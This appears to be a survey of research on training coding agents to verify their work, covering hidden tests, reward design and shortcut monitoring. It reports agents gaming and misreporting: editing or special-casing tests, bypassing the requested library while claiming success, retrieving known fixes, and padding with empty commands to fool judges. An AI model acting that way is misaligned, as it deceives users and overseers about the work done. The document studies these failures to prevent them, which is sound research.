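If 40% of first patches are correct, the check accepts 13% of wrong ones, and the agent repairs half of those it rejects, checking raises the success rate by 26 percentage points. The test on `[2, 4]` gains nothing for this bug because it accepts every patch that fails only on an empty list. An outcome reward therefore favours substantive checks without anyone having to label them. If the agent could run the grading tests, it would already know which patches would score zero, so a test of its own could not raise the reward.

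This incentive is weak, though. The reward doesn't discourage the test on `[2, 4]`, since running it leaves the patch unchanged. The agent also has to try good checks fairly often before training can reinforce them.

### Visible, read-only and withheld tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compared tests that agents could read and edit, tests they could only read, and tests they could not see. It used a language model to alter the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task. A correct solution fails these tests, so any pass counted as cheating. Some tasks had one wrong expected value, such as `average([2, 4]) == 4`, and others had an extra assertion that contradicted a correct one. The prompt told agents to stop and report faulty tests, and not to modify them.

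GPT-5 with full access passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with a contradiction. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer, or that gave different answers to the same input on successive calls.

Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored most of their performance on those tasks and stopped them from gaining by editing tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code to fit particular tests.

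The near-zero rate partly results from the design, because an agent is unlikely to match a wrong answer it has never seen. Withholding tests removes an opportunity to cheat, but this result doesn't show that agents check their work any better. Zhong and colleagues also found that, even with full access to the tests, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9% when it could end a task by flagging it for a human. A plain outcome reward gives no credit for flagging, because the task remains unsolved.

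The exact rates may be too high or too low because altering the tests broke some of the test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found broken files for 54 of 348 SWE-bench tasks when the alteration was one wrong value and 66 of 348 when it was a contradiction, including some files that no longer compiled. An agent that repaired such a file and then passed would count as cheating, while one that only tailored its code to the tests could not pass. The rates also come from 2025 models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reuses the short programming problems with six frontier models, but its agents could always run the visible tests, so it does not update the comparison of access levels.

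More recent work supports some of these findings. *SpecBench* (2026) lets agents see tests of individual features but withholds tests that combine those features as a user would. Every frontier agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the withheld ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Not every gap reflects cheating, since an agent can build two features honestly and still make a mistake in combining them.

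*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) estimates how much agents lose when some tests are hidden. Agents handled a series of requests on the same codebase, with or without access to the tests from earlier requests. The tests for the new request were always hidden. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 points higher when they could see the earlier tests. Developers can therefore show an agent the regression tests and hide only those for the new behaviour, so that the agent still has to work out what the request means.

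### Two agents and a hidden suite of 222 tests

An agent can build for a test suite even when it cannot read the tests. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of interface components, switching the web framework from React to Angular. The agents had to deliver a library that other developers could add to their own applications. The original source code served as the specification, so the expected behaviour was clear.

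The grading suite had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser, for instance by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. Browser tests can only check a component that appears on a page, so they ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library.

Ma and colleagues tested two versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts under each of three conditions:

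- **No access.** The prompt told the agent to verify its work against the original and stop when it believed the work was complete and correct.
- **Access with a caution.** The agent could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Access without the caution.** The prompt said the work was done when the tests passed and the agent had covered what the task required.

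A high score could come from the library or from code written directly into the demo. Ma and colleagues therefore inspected four parts of each table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a part as bypassing the library if the demo contained its own version.

| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Parts bypassing the library in each run, out of 4 |
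|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No access | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Access with a caution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Access with a caution | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Access without the caution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Access without the caution | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

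Without access, all six agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, missing between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. With access, eleven of twelve runs scored 221 or 222, but seven of the twelve bypassed the library for at least one part. They bypassed it for 20 of the 48 parts across all twelve runs. For twelve of those parts, the library contained a working version that the demo never called. For the other eight, the library had no working version.

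The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 was an exception. The agent looked at the help text for the test command but never ran the tests, and it built a real library, much like the ones built in the runs without access.

Ma and colleagues replaced the library's code with a no-op, the same crude mutant that exposes weak tests, to confirm that the twelve versions were unused. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code was removed. In a Claude run whose demo used the library, the same change broke 12 of the 29. The grading tests therefore meaningfully tested the demo, but in the GPT-5.5 run they barely tested the library the user had asked for.

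The agents did not mention the problem in their final reports. One GPT-5.5 agent reported that it had implemented the table, with sorting, selection and resizing, and that the tests had passed. It had written everything in a single 1,758-line application file and had created no library.

Access also seems to have displaced the agents' own checks. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access and none in any of its six runs with access. But the tests that agents wrote without access were not very good at finding what was missing. They tested the code in isolation, and no agent tried its table in a browser as a user would. Five of the six never considered it, and the other considered it but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic".

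The study covers one task, with three runs per cell, and it changed what agents could use rather than training them. Agents with access also got read-only demo pages for the original table, which may explain part of their higher scores. The results also depend on the grader's design, because the tests ran on the agent's own demo. The researchers built a demo around the agent's library only when the agent supplied none. Had they done this for every run, code hidden in the agent's demo would have earned no credit. Ma and colleagues reply that a demo is the normal way to test such a library, and that a competent developer would have connected the demo to the library. Both points can be true, and a developer who trains agents can fix the grader more easily than the agent's judgement.

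### Keeping the answer out of reach

Withholding the test files does not help if the agent can find the answer elsewhere. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to repair bugs and looked for rewards that did not reflect completed work. Before the researchers added defences, agents read the project's history, which could reveal the existing repair, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. Agents also edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% and downloaded the repair at a rate of 1.9%. In about 2.5% of the tasks inspected, the grading program itself applied the developers' repair, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work.

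The defences withhold the tests until grading, undo any changes to them, and prevent the agent from accessing the known repair. They also record setup failures separately, so they do not count as wrong patches. Du and colleagues caution that the defences address only the failures they observed and that agents may find other shortcuts.

### Whether an outcome reward teaches checking

When the tests are withheld and most shortcuts are closed, an outcome reward should make agents run useful checks more often. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured whether this happened. They built 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases. For each task, an agent removed a working feature from a project, described what it should do, and wrote tests based on how the original code behaved. Another agent searched the task for leftover traces of the solution, and the researchers dropped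 tasks where it found a usable one.

They then trained MiMo-V2.5 with a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. The model attempted each task 32 times and could not see the grading tests. An attempt earned 1 if its code passed the tests and 0 otherwise, and the model got no bonus for checking its work.

Ye and colleagues counted the distinct verification commands an agent ran after its last edit, including project tests, temporary test programs and direct runs of the program. They compared this count between early and late attempts during training, and between the first and last three checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on three outside benchmarks.

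| Tasks | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| CodeMidas training tasks | 2.03 | 2.53 |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to existing projects) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| ProgramBench (whole programs) | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2.01 | 2.61 |

Checking increased on all four sets of tasks, but only slightly on ProgramBench. Even late in training, SWE-bench Pro attempts averaged fewer than one check after the last edit, so some must have ended without one.

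On 200 separate tasks, attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own check were 4.2 percentage points more likely to pass than those without one (95% interval, 1.8 to 6.6). The comparison includes only attempts on the same task by the same version of the model, so task difficulty and stage of training cannot explain the difference. But an agent may be more likely to have time for a check when the attempt is already going well, which could explain some of it.

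The pass rate on those 200 tasks rose from 35.0% to 44.7% during training. Checking would account for less than half of that gain, even if it caused the whole 4.2-point difference and training had taken the agent from never checking to always checking. The agent also searched more of each codebase before editing and worked out more of its code in advance, which may have helped.

Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their training runs, which also used withheld tests and a reward of 0 or 1. They compared 420 attempts from the beginning of the run with 420 from the end. The agent reread a file it had edited in 73.6% of the early attempts and 98.1% of the late ones, and it ran the test suite in 85.0% and 93.6%. It reproduced the failure before editing in only 6.7% of the early attempts and 11.2% of the late ones. That low rate is disappointing because a reproduction is usually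 much better evidence than rereading the patch.

An outcome reward can therefore make checking more common, but neither study shows that it makes the checks more substantive. The agent with the `[2, 4]` test would raise the count of verification commands as much as one that ran `average([])`. Neither study trained an otherwise identical model with visible grading tests, so the increase may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from hiding the tests. To find out what a reward for good checks would add, researchers would have to compare it with training on correctness alone.

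### One reward for a long attempt

Withheld tests give the agent no feedback while it works. In the training run that Du and colleagues analysed, the average attempt grew from 47 turns to 83, but each attempt still received only a single score of 0 or 1. That score cannot show whether a failure came from the wrong file, a poor edit or a misread test result.

The model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same result, because every advantage is then zero. Du and colleagues had the model make eight attempts at each task. Early in the run, all eight attempts had the same result for 44.7% of tasks. By the final pass through the training set, the share had risen to 51.4%, mostly because the model now solved more tasks on all eight attempts.

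The problem would have been worse without screening. Another model attempted each candidate task four times. It failed every attempt on 72.7% of the tasks and succeeded every time on 13.4%, leaving about 14% with mixed results. Du and colleagues trained only on those. In a smaller comparison, a model trained on randomly chosen tasks showed no net improvement, while one trained on the same number of screened tasks improved. Ye and colleagues also kept only tasks with mixed results.

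Developers could give agents a little more information without showing them the whole test suite. Ma and colleagues suggest experiments in which agents can run the tests only a limited number of times, see only how many fail, or get a verdict only at the end. It is not yet known whether any of these would help agents without leading them to tailor their work to the tests.

### When the hidden tests are wrong

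An agent can check its work well and still receive the wrong reward if the task is flawed. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

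In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the user had not requested. One set of tests for pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue. A correct fix that used another name would fail as soon as the tests loaded. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task did not describe. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

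No check based on the issue could reveal these requirements. If every attempt fails, training only wastes computing time. If a few attempts happen to meet the hidden requirement, training rewards guessing or recall. On a Django task whose tests required an unstated parameter, `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. In training, that attempt would earn a reward. Another agent could write a sound fix, test it properly and still receive zero, and the update would then discourage the testing along with the fix.

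OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that advice and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. A researcher working with investigator agents judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. The problems again included overly strict tests and requirements missing from the description.

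Some tests had the opposite fault and would pass an incomplete repair. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The true share may be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failures, and a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. Ma and colleagues cite a SWE-bench study by Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) in which 29.6% of patches that passed the tests behaved differently from the developers' repair. Some of those differences may be harmless, so the figure is not a rate of false acceptance.

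When the grader accepts wrong patches, the agent has less incentive to check its work, because it gains no reward from repairing a fault that the grader misses. In the earlier example, a good check raised the success rate by 26 points. If the grading tests accepted 30% of wrong patches, and the agent's check caught those patches as often as other wrong patches, checking would raise the reward by only 18 points.

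Ye and colleagues looked for both kinds of error before training. Their tests could require a particular type of exception, for example, but not specific wording that the task left open. They had an agent attempt each task four times, and a reviewing agent compared its code with the task description and the test results. They dropped tasks whose tests accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. The model trained on the 5,545 remaining tasks scored 4.6 points higher on DeepSWE, another set of repair tasks, than a model trained on about 8,000 unfiltered ones. On SWE-bench Pro the difference was only 0.6 points. The filtering also removed unstable environments, leaked solutions and tasks that were too easy or too hard, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better tests.

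## Rewarding agents for carrying out checks

Developers who want agents to check their work more often can reward the checks as well as the finished work. The simplest design adds a fixed bonus, say 0.2, whenever an agent runs a test before it reports. An uninformative test, such as the one on `[2, 4]`, would earn the full bonus, and a computer-use agent could likewise earn one for an uninformative screenshot. A correct patch earns 1.0, so the bonus may seem harmless.

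GRPO can erase the difference in size, however. Suppose four attempts at the `average([])` repair all fail, and the agent ran a test in one of them. The rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.0866, so the attempt with the test has an advantage of

$$\frac{0.2 - 0.05}{0.0866} \approx 1.73$$

If one attempt had succeeded instead and none had earned a bonus, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt would have an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, which is also 1.73. Training would therefore reinforce a useless test in a failed attempt as strongly as the only correct patch.

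The effect of the bonus depends on what else is in the group:

| Group of four attempts | Advantage with a test | Advantage without a test |
|---|---|---|
| All fail, one includes a test | 1.73 | −0.58 each |
| All succeed, one includes a test | 1.73 | −0.58 each |
| One succeeds without a test, one fails with a test, two fail without one | −0.24 | 1.70 for the success, −0.73 for each failure |

In the last group, the bonus only reduces the penalty for failing. In the other two, it alone determines the advantages, and cutting it to 0.01 would not change them. Groups like these two are common, and made up about half of those in Du and colleagues' training run.

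Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Ye and colleagues did, restores the difference in size, giving the lone test an advantage of 0.15 and the lone success 0.75. But when every attempt fails, the model can still learn only from the bonus.

Developers can also try to avoid these groups. In *Orchard*, an open-source system for training agents, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) generate up to 16 attempts at each task and try to assemble a group of eight with three to five successes. A bonus of 0.2 cannot raise a failed attempt's reward above the average of such a group.

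### What agents learn to do for a reward

If an agent gets a bonus for testing, it can earn that bonus with much less effort than good testing takes. It can write a trivial test such as `assert True`, or repeat the same command if every run earns a reward. If a language model awards the bonus, the agent can print "All tests passed", which the model may accept as proof.

Two of these responses have appeared in training. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent for completing stages of its work, such as reproducing a bug, and had a language model judge some of them. They worried that the agent would rerun the same test to look persistent, so they added penalties for empty commands. A model trained without the penalties learned to fill its attempts with `echo`, a command that prints fixed text, and with repeated commands that read files or did nothing. It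 had found that looking busy could satisfy the judge, even though it earned no bonus for each test.

The case for expecting trivial tests is more indirect. Agents already write many weak tests without a bonus, and a flat bonus gives them no reason to write better ones. To show that a bonus makes tests worse, researchers would have to compare the tests the same model writes before and after training with the bonus.

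### A rubric for the whole attempt

Peng and colleagues replaced the flat bonus with a score from a language-model judge. The judge reads the issue, the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output, and the final patch. It scores seven criteria from 0 to 1, citing specific commands and results. The process reward is a weighted average of these scores. All but one of the criteria, which concerns the repair itself, cover how the agent checked its work.

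| Criterion | Weight | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Fix quality | 0.15 | A small patch that addresses the cause, in files the agent has read |
| Relevance | 0.18 | A test that shows the bug before the repair and rechecks it afterwards |
| Coverage | 0.12 | Edge cases as well as the main case |
| Rigour | 0.15 | Exact assertions instead of printed messages |
| Discriminativeness | 0.14 | Tests that a wrong patch would fail |
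| Regression guard | 0.12 | A deliberate run of the relevant existing tests |
| Verification integrity | 0.14 | Tests that really ran, and failures that the agent acted on |

The judge also receives the developers' patch and the names of the hidden fail-to-pass tests. It uses them only to score relevance, coverage and discriminativeness, and it must not penalise an agent for fixing the bug differently or for not running tests the agent could not see. This information helps the judge catch misreadings of the bug that it might otherwise share with the agent. A judge that saw only the agent's work might accept `average(None) == 0` as a relevant test, but the developers' patch shows that the bug concerns empty lists.

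An agent can still earn some reward for a perfunctory test. Suppose it asserts that `average([2, 4]) == 3`, sees the test pass and submits the wrong patch. By the rubric's wording, it could get full marks for rigour and integrity and none for the other checking criteria, a total of 0.29 before fix quality is counted. An agent that asserted `average([]) == 0` before and after a correct repair, then ran the project's tests, would get 0.79 even with half marks for coverage. The second agent should score higher, but an agent that ran no test would get 0, so the agent with the `[2, 4]` test could still score highest in a group of failed attempts.

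To assess discriminativeness, the judge predicts whether a wrong patch would fail the test. A developer could instead run the test on a wrong patch and base the reward on the result.

### Penalising the response to a failure

The rubric's main rule is that the judge may lower a score for an error message in the output only if the agent mishandles the error, for instance by ignoring a failed test, misdescribing its output or submitting anyway.

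Good checks often produce errors. Reproducing the invented bug, for example, raises a `ZeroDivisionError`. If the judge deducted points for every error, training would push the agent towards checks that are almost certain to pass, such as `average([2, 4])`.

An agent that sees "1 failed, 47 passed" and submits without dealing with the failure should get 0 for integrity. But integrity carries 14% of the weight, so an agent with full marks on everything else would still score 0.86. A developer who considers ignored failures unacceptable could set the whole process reward to 0 whenever the integrity score is 0.

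### Whether the rubric improved the agent

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in several ways and averaged three evaluation runs on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 61.4% |
| Outcome reward with balanced groups | 69.1% |
| Outcome reward plus imitation of a stronger model | 69.3% |
| Rubric-based process reward | 69.7% |

The process reward supplements the outcome reward and is meant to distinguish attempts that the grading tests score alike. It scored 0.6 points higher than the outcome reward with balanced groups, a difference of three tasks out of 500, and may not have increased the number of correct repairs. The comparison tests the rubric as a whole, so it cannot show which criteria helped.

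However, the rubric covered more than the number of repairs, and the judge's average score rose to 0.76 during training. The same judge also supplied the reward, and training an agent on a judge's scores usually raises those scores. The figure that breaks down the score shows improvements in fix quality, relevance, coverage, regression guarding and integrity, but it omits rigour and discriminativeness, the two criteria that most directly separate substantive checks from perfunctory ones. Comparing how many mutants the agent's tests catch before and after training would be more convincing evidence that its checks improved.

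### Penalties for empty commands

Wang and colleagues combine three signals, and their formula shows how a process reward can be kept below an outcome reward. The agent first writes a plan, which a language model divides into stages with conditions to meet. The outcome *α* is 1 if the finished work passes the grading tests and −1 if it fails. The stage reward *β* is 1 if the stage met its conditions and −1 otherwise. Each command in the stage then receives

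$$r = \alpha + w\beta, \qquad w = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } \alpha = 1 \\ 0.2 & \text{if } \alpha = -1 \end{cases}$$

A command in a successful attempt therefore earns 1.5 or 0.5, and one in a failed attempt earns −0.8 or −1.2, so good process cannot lift a failed attempt above a successful one. The stage rewards apply only when every attempt in the group fails or when at least 75% succeed. In all other groups, the model learns from the outcome alone.

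The third signal can only lower the reward. If a command breaks any of six rules, its reward drops to −1, unless it was already lower. The rules penalise:

- the third run in a row of the same command;
- rerunning a command within a stage when the agent has changed nothing;
- commands that do nothing, such as `true` or `sleep 5`;
- `echo` and similar commands that print fixed text;
- scripts that contain nothing but fixed print statements;
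- a turn before the last one in which the agent takes no action.

The conditions and rules are written partly in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Software can apply the six rules exactly, but it cannot guarantee that the language model's judgments about the stages are correct.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without the penalties to measure their effect. The starting model resolved 44.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training raised this to 56.0% with the penalties and 49.4% without them. The model trained without penalties used 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with them. It also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the starting model, while repetition almost disappeared in the model trained with penalties.

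The rules penalised repetition directly, so the drop in it is unsurprising. The 6.6-point difference in tasks resolved is better evidence because it was measured by the benchmark's own tests. The comparison comes from short runs of one small model, but the explanation is plausible: empty commands took up space in the agent's context without helping it repair anything.

These rules stop an agent from padding its work, but they do not identify weak tests. A script containing only `print("All tests complete")` breaks one of the rules. The earlier script that called `average([])`, caught the error and then printed the same line would not break any, because it runs real code, and neither would the test on `[2, 4]`.

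### Monitoring how the agent got its result

Training can also penalize an agent for how it reached a passing patch. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* checks a log of commands, network requests, version-control operations and edited files for shortcuts, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the developers' fix. It reduces the reward when it finds one.

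The Qwen Team first looked at which shortcuts raised its model's success rate. The model resolved 60.0% of training tasks overall, but only 41.5% in attempts where it tampered with the grading program, probably because the team had already closed many obvious loopholes. In attempts where it retrieved an existing solution, it resolved 72.3%. It did this in only 4.3% of attempts, but an outcome reward would encourage it.

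During training, an agent can find shortcuts that nobody listed at the start. The team therefore reviews new attempts periodically, focusing on those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If a reviewing agent finds a recurring shortcut, the team adds it to the list before training continues.

The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Result | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
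|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With monitoring, the agent solved far more tasks without a detected shortcut, but its total pass rate fell by almost eight points. A developer who looked only at the total pass rate would conclude that monitoring had made the agent worse.

The first two rows come from the monitor, so any shortcut it missed counts as a clean pass. The team's regular reviews reduce this problem but cannot remove it. The monitor also targeted stolen answers rather than empty checks. The same method could penalise an agent that submits after a failed test, since both events appear in the log, but these results do not show how well that would work.

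Watching the agent does not help if the task itself is faulty, so the team used a separate quality judge to screen tasks before training. The judge could explore each project and run commands, and it decided whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Compared with human labels, it was good at recognising clear instructions but weaker at deciding whether tests matched them. Even when it could consult the developers' patch, about a quarter of the matches it reported were wrong. Training on the screened tasks still improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

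### Four safeguards and how they fail

Developers can combine four safeguards against empty checking, each of which leaves a gap:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus only if the patch is correct | Earning a reward for testing broken work | Any test earns the bonus once the patch is right |
| Cap on the process reward | Earning more by adding checks without limit | GRPO can magnify the capped amount |
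| Penalties without bonuses | Known kinds of padding | The agent can avoid penalties by not checking |
| Judge that sees execution records | Claims that the output contradicts | The judge makes mistakes |

A bonus that depends on success gives no reward for tests in a failed attempt, whether they are good or bad. It also leaves the second row of the first table unchanged. If all four attempts succeed and only one includes the `[2, 4]` test, that attempt still has an advantage of 1.73. Wang and colleagues compromise by giving stage rewards some weight after a failure and more after a success.

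Under Wang and colleagues' formula, capping the reward at a small value also does not guarantee a small effect on training. Suppose all four attempts fail, each with two commands in the testing stage, and only one attempt meets the stage's conditions. One of its two commands is useful and the other is an `echo`. The useful command receives −0.8, the `echo` receives −1 after its penalty, and the six commands in the other attempts receive −1.2. Wang and colleagues compare commands within the same stage, which gives advantages of 2.33 for the useful command, 0.90 for the `echo` and −0.54 for the rest. Because the `echo` has a positive advantage, training would reinforce it despite the penalty. This case may be rare, since repetition nearly disappeared in their experiment.

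Using only penalties avoids rewarding agents for mere activity, but an agent can avoid breaking rules about commands by running none. It needs another reason to check its work, such as the stage rewards or the chance to fix a bug before the hidden tests expose it. Fixed rules can also penalize sensible work. To investigate a test that fails only occasionally, an agent has to run it several times without changing anything, which two of the six rules forbid.

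A judge with execution records can recognise this situation and allow the repeated runs. It can also check a claim such as "all tests pass" against the recorded output. But when Wang and colleagues had a language model audit their judge, it found errors in 4.84% of 5,912 stage rewards. The most common cause was that the judge could read only part of a long record. Peng and colleagues' judge has a similar limitation. It receives only the beginning and end of long outputs, so it could miss a warning in the middle. Such errors matter more in training than in an audit, because training rewards the agent for producing work that the judge wrongly approves.

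Any design that rewards checking can produce too much of it. Coverage and regression guarding make up 24% of Peng and colleagues' rubric, which may encourage an agent to test a corrected spelling mistake as thoroughly as a new feature. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write more tests, its costs rose but it did not resolve more tasks.

A developer could subtract a small penalty from the reward for each check, say 0.05. In the earlier example, where 40% of first patches were correct, a good check raised the success rate by 26 points, so checking would still increase the average reward. If 95% of first patches were correct, the same check would add only about 2 points, and skipping it would give a higher average reward. But GRPO magnifies penalties just as it magnifies bonuses. If four attempts succeed and only one includes a check, that attempt has an advantage of −1.73. An agent trained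 mostly on tasks it can already solve would learn to stop checking, and it might also skip checks on tasks where it often fails.

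## Rewarding checks for catching wrong solutions

A flat bonus for testing gives the same reward for `average([2, 4])` as for `average([])`. To tell such tests apart, developers can run each one on programs they know are wrong and reward the tests those programs fail. Mohsin and colleagues trained a coding agent this way. In their earlier search experiment, the scaffold compared patched code with the original. Here the reward includes the comparison with wrong code, so the agent should learn on its own to write tests that distinguish wrong code from correct code.

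Qwen3-Coder-30B was first fine-tuned on 5,061 recorded attempts at 230 SWE-bench Verified issues. Attempts got more weight if they produced a confirmed correct patch, explored new parts of the code, or finished in fewer steps. Reinforcement learning then used the same 230 issues.

### From a patch and a test to a score

The agent makes six attempts at each issue, and each attempt produces a patch and a test. Scoring an attempt takes five steps:

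1. The training software makes faulty variants of the patch. It uses fixed rules, such as changing a boundary or a value, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which writes subtler variants.
2. It runs the agent's test on the variants and shows the agent any that the test missed. The agent can revise its patch or test for up to three rounds, but extra rounds cost it some reward.
3. It adds the patches from the other five attempts to the variants, runs the grading tests on all of them, and removes every program that passes.
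4. It runs the agent's test on the remaining programs and counts how many the test catches.
5. It compares the test's verdict on the agent's own patch with the verdict of the grading tests.

The agent never sees the grading tests or their verdicts.

Removing the programs that pass the grading tests means the agent doesn't have to catch equivalent mutants, which no test can detect. But it also removes wrong programs that the grading tests miss. For example, if those tests cover only `[]` and `[2, 4]`, a mutant that returns 0 for any one-item list passes them and is removed. An agent that wrote `average([5]) == 5` would catch that mutant but get no reward for it.

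A test gets credit for catching a program only if an assertion fails. A crash does not count, which denies credit to tests that merely break, but also affects good ones. For example, `assert average([]) == 0` crashes on the patch that handles only `None`. To earn credit, the agent would have to write something like this:

```python
try:
    result = average([])
except ZeroDivisionError:
    result = "error"
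assert result == 0
```

The rule still seems worthwhile. When Mohsin and colleagues let crashes count, the share of held-out issues solved fell from 43.0% to 39.6%.

The detection score is

$$V = \frac{\text{wrong programs caught}}{\text{wrong programs tried}} + 0.5\,[\text{all caught}] - \text{penalty}$$

A test loses 0.5 for passing the agent's own wrong patch (false acceptance) and 0.25 for failing a correct one (false rejection). A test that correctly accepts the agent's patch scores 0.75 if it catches six of eight wrong programs and 1.5 if it catches all eight. The `[2, 4]` test would lose 0.5 for accepting the `None` patch, though it could earn some of that back by catching variants that multiply instead of dividing.

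### Why correctness comes first in the reward

The total reward is

$$R = 3.0\,C + 1.0\,V + 0.4\,E + 0.2\,P$$

*C* is 1 if the patch passes the grading tests and 0 otherwise. *E* scores where the agent made its edits, and *P* scores whether it reproduced the bug first. *E* and *P* both range from 0 to 1, and they count only if the patch is correct or *V* is positive.

Since *V* runs from −0.5 to 1.5, the side rewards add between −0.5 and 2.1. A correct patch adds 3.0, so it scores at least 2.5, while a wrong patch scores at most 2.1. An agent therefore cannot make up for a wrong patch with a good test.

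This fixes the order of the rewards, but GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so the order does not determine which advantages are positive. Two groups of six show the difference:

| Group | Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches wrong | One test catches every scored program but accepts the agent's own patch | 1.6 | 2.24 |
| | Five tests catch nothing and accept the agent's own patch | −0.5 | −0.45 |
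| All patches correct | Five tests catch every scored program | 5.1 | 0.45 |
| | One test catches nothing | 3.6 | −2.24 |

In the table, *E* and *P* get full marks wherever they count. In the first group, training reinforces a wrong patch along with its test. In the second, it discourages a correct patch because the test is weak.

The formula also gives a high score to a test that rejects everything. An agent could call the patched function and then write `assert False`, which would catch every wrong program. If the patch is wrong, this test also gives the right verdict, so *V* is 1.5, the maximum. If the patch is correct, the test loses only 0.25 and scores 1.25, more than a careful test that catches seven programs out of eight. This penalty for false rejection looks too small to deal with such tests, although Mohsin and colleagues argue that it does. The trained agent's tests accepted 80%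 of correct repairs, so it did not adopt this trick. It may rarely have written such tests before training, which would have left little to reinforce.

### Sharing credit among assertions

A single reward for the whole attempt cannot show which assertion did the work. Mohsin and colleagues therefore divide one unit of credit for each caught fault equally among the assertions that catch it. (They can also give some kinds of fault more weight.)

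Suppose assertion A alone catches one fault, and A and B both catch another. A gets 1 unit of credit for the first fault, and A and B get 0.5 each for the second. A therefore gets 75% of the total credit and B gets 25%.

Adding the assertions one at a time, in each possible order, gives the same shares. If A comes first, it catches both faults and B catches nothing new. If B comes first, it catches one fault and A catches the other. Averaging over the two orders credits A with 1.5 faults and B with 0.5. This average is the *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide credit among contributors.

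Each assertion's share, *c*, multiplies the advantage of its text by 1 + *βc*, where *β* sets the strength of the bonus. If the attempt's advantage is 1.2 and *β* is 1, assertion A gets 2.1, B gets 1.5, and everything else stays at 1.2. The bonus applies only when the attempt's advantage is positive and either the patch is correct or the test caught every wrong program.

Adding a second copy of B would reduce the share for each copy to about 17%, from 25% for B alone. This discourages repetition only mildly, because the two copies together would still receive a third of the credit. To calculate the shares, the software has to run each assertion separately, because an ordinary test stops at its first failure.

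Other researchers have used mutants in rewards. According to Mohsin and colleagues, MIST-RL, by Zhu and colleagues (2026), rewards each test for faults that earlier tests missed and penalises redundancy. Under such a rule, B would earn credit only if it came before A. Ockhamareto, by Huang and colleagues (2026), also directs credit to particular parts of a test, but considers both the size of the test suite and the faults it catches. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao and colleagues reward tests that a separate agent writes.

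### What the detection reward added

Mohsin and colleagues evaluated the agent on 270 SWE-bench Verified issues held out from training. *Verifier precision* is the share of correct patches among those that pass the agent's tests.

| Training | Issues solved on the first attempt | Verifier precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for correctness only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
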